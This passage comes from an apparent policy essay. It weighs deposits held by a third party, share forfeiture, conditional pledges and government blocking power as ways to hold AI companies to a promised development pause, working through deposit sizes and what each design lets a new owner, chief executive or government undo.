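Congress had passed no such law by early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who wants little regulation, as Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

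### Money held by somebody else

A company could instead deposit money with a third party and lose the money if it breaks its promise. American coal companies do something similar when they post a bond before opening a surface mine. If the company abandons the mine, the state spends the money on restoring the land. Some states let the largest companies merely promise to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. So a company has to hand over the money when it makes its promise.

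No leading AI company is known to have made such a deposit. To be large enough, it must satisfy

D > G / q,

where D is the deposit, G is what the company would gain by breaking the promise and q is the chance that it would lose the money if it did.

Suppose a company of Anthropic's size, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, has promised a three-month pause. Breaking the promise would preserve its lead, which we can assume is worth an extra $17 billion in revenue over the next year. If half of that is left after the cost of extra computing, G is $8.5 billion. Investors might value the lead more highly. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 5 percent rise would be worth about $48 billion.

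| Gain from breaking the promise | Deposit if loss is certain | If the chance is 80% | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $17 billion |
| $48 billion | $48 billion | $60 billion | $97 billion |

The deposit has to exceed the amount shown. These amounts are all far above the fines in American laws already in force. Good inspectors can reduce the deposit needed. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 80 percent lowers the smaller deposit by more than $6 billion.

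If the company's leaders valued the pause itself at $3 billion and any breach were certain to be detected, a deposit of $5.5 billion would be enough. But a deposit meant to hold their successors to the pledge has to be large enough to deter the least committed of them from breaking it.

A deposit is expensive when the event that triggers the pledge may be years away. The holder could keep the money in government bonds, but the company might earn, say, 8 percentage points more a year by investing it in its own business. On $17 billion, that difference would cost the company about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $7 billion over five years. The deposit needed can also change quickly. If the gain from a breach grows in proportion to revenue, a deposit that was just sufficient in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, would have covered about 8 percent of the gain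 a year later.

Shares would solve part of this problem, because their value rises with the company's. If breaking the promise would gain the company 5 percent of its value, and the breach had a 50 percent chance of being detected, the company would have to forfeit new shares worth about a tenth of its value to offset the gain. The existing owners would bear the loss, including anyone who had bought the company since it made the promise.

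Companies may not volunteer to put down a deposit. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines accounts whose balances would be forfeited if the smokers failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, so deposits can change behaviour, but only 11 percent accepted it. A government might have to make the deposit a condition of training very large models.

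A large deposit could also force a company to pause when it shouldn't, for instance while a reckless rival pulled ahead. Setting the penalty for an override in Lohmann's model presents the same difficulty. The contract could provide for the money to be returned in such a case, but someone other than the company would have to decide whether the exception applied.

### What a new owner, leader or government could undo

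The designs differ most in what happens after control changes hands.

| Design | The company is sold | It gets a new chief executive | A new government takes office | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards body | The buyer can leave | The new leader can leave, if the board agrees | It can appoint laxer supervisors | The company, by leaving |
| Embedded evaluators, by contract | They stay only if the contract binds the buyer | They stay until the contract allows the company to end it | Little changes | The company, when the contract permits |
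| Conditional pledge | The buyer can resume, which releases the rivals | The same | It can withdraw antitrust guidance | Any one of the companies |
| Government power to block | The power still applies | The power still applies | Officials can decline to use it | Congress, or a court |
| Deposit | The money stays with the holder | The money stays with the holder | It could order the holder to return the money, if the law allowed | The company and the holder together |

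A conditional pledge has a weakness that the payoff table doesn't show. If any one of five signatories changes its mind, the other four are freed, so the pledge faces five times as many changes of leadership as a promise by one company. If each company had a 12 percent chance of replacing its chief executive in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance that all five would keep theirs for the year would be only 53 percent, though most successors would presumably keep the pledge. If the company being bought is British, the buyer could at least bind itself to keep the evaluators through a post-offer undertaking.

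Government power is almost the reverse, because it survives anything that happens inside a company but depends on officials whom a president can probably dismiss after the *Slaughter* ruling. An agency that may block a model can also choose not to. The waiting period is sturdier because it would run automatically from the end of training. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied. Mowshowitz agreed on both points. Under these provisions, state prosecutors and injured people could still go to court if a later president stopped enforcing the federal law.

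The company cannot withdraw a deposit on its own, but it and the holder could agree to return the money early. OpenAI and Microsoft weakened their AGI clause by mutual agreement, because nobody who wanted to keep it had a right to object. The contract should require that any early return also have the consent of someone who would prefer the pause, such as a safety organisation that would receive part of the money after a breach. That organisation would have a financial reason to find a breach, so an independent panel should rule on whether one had occurred.
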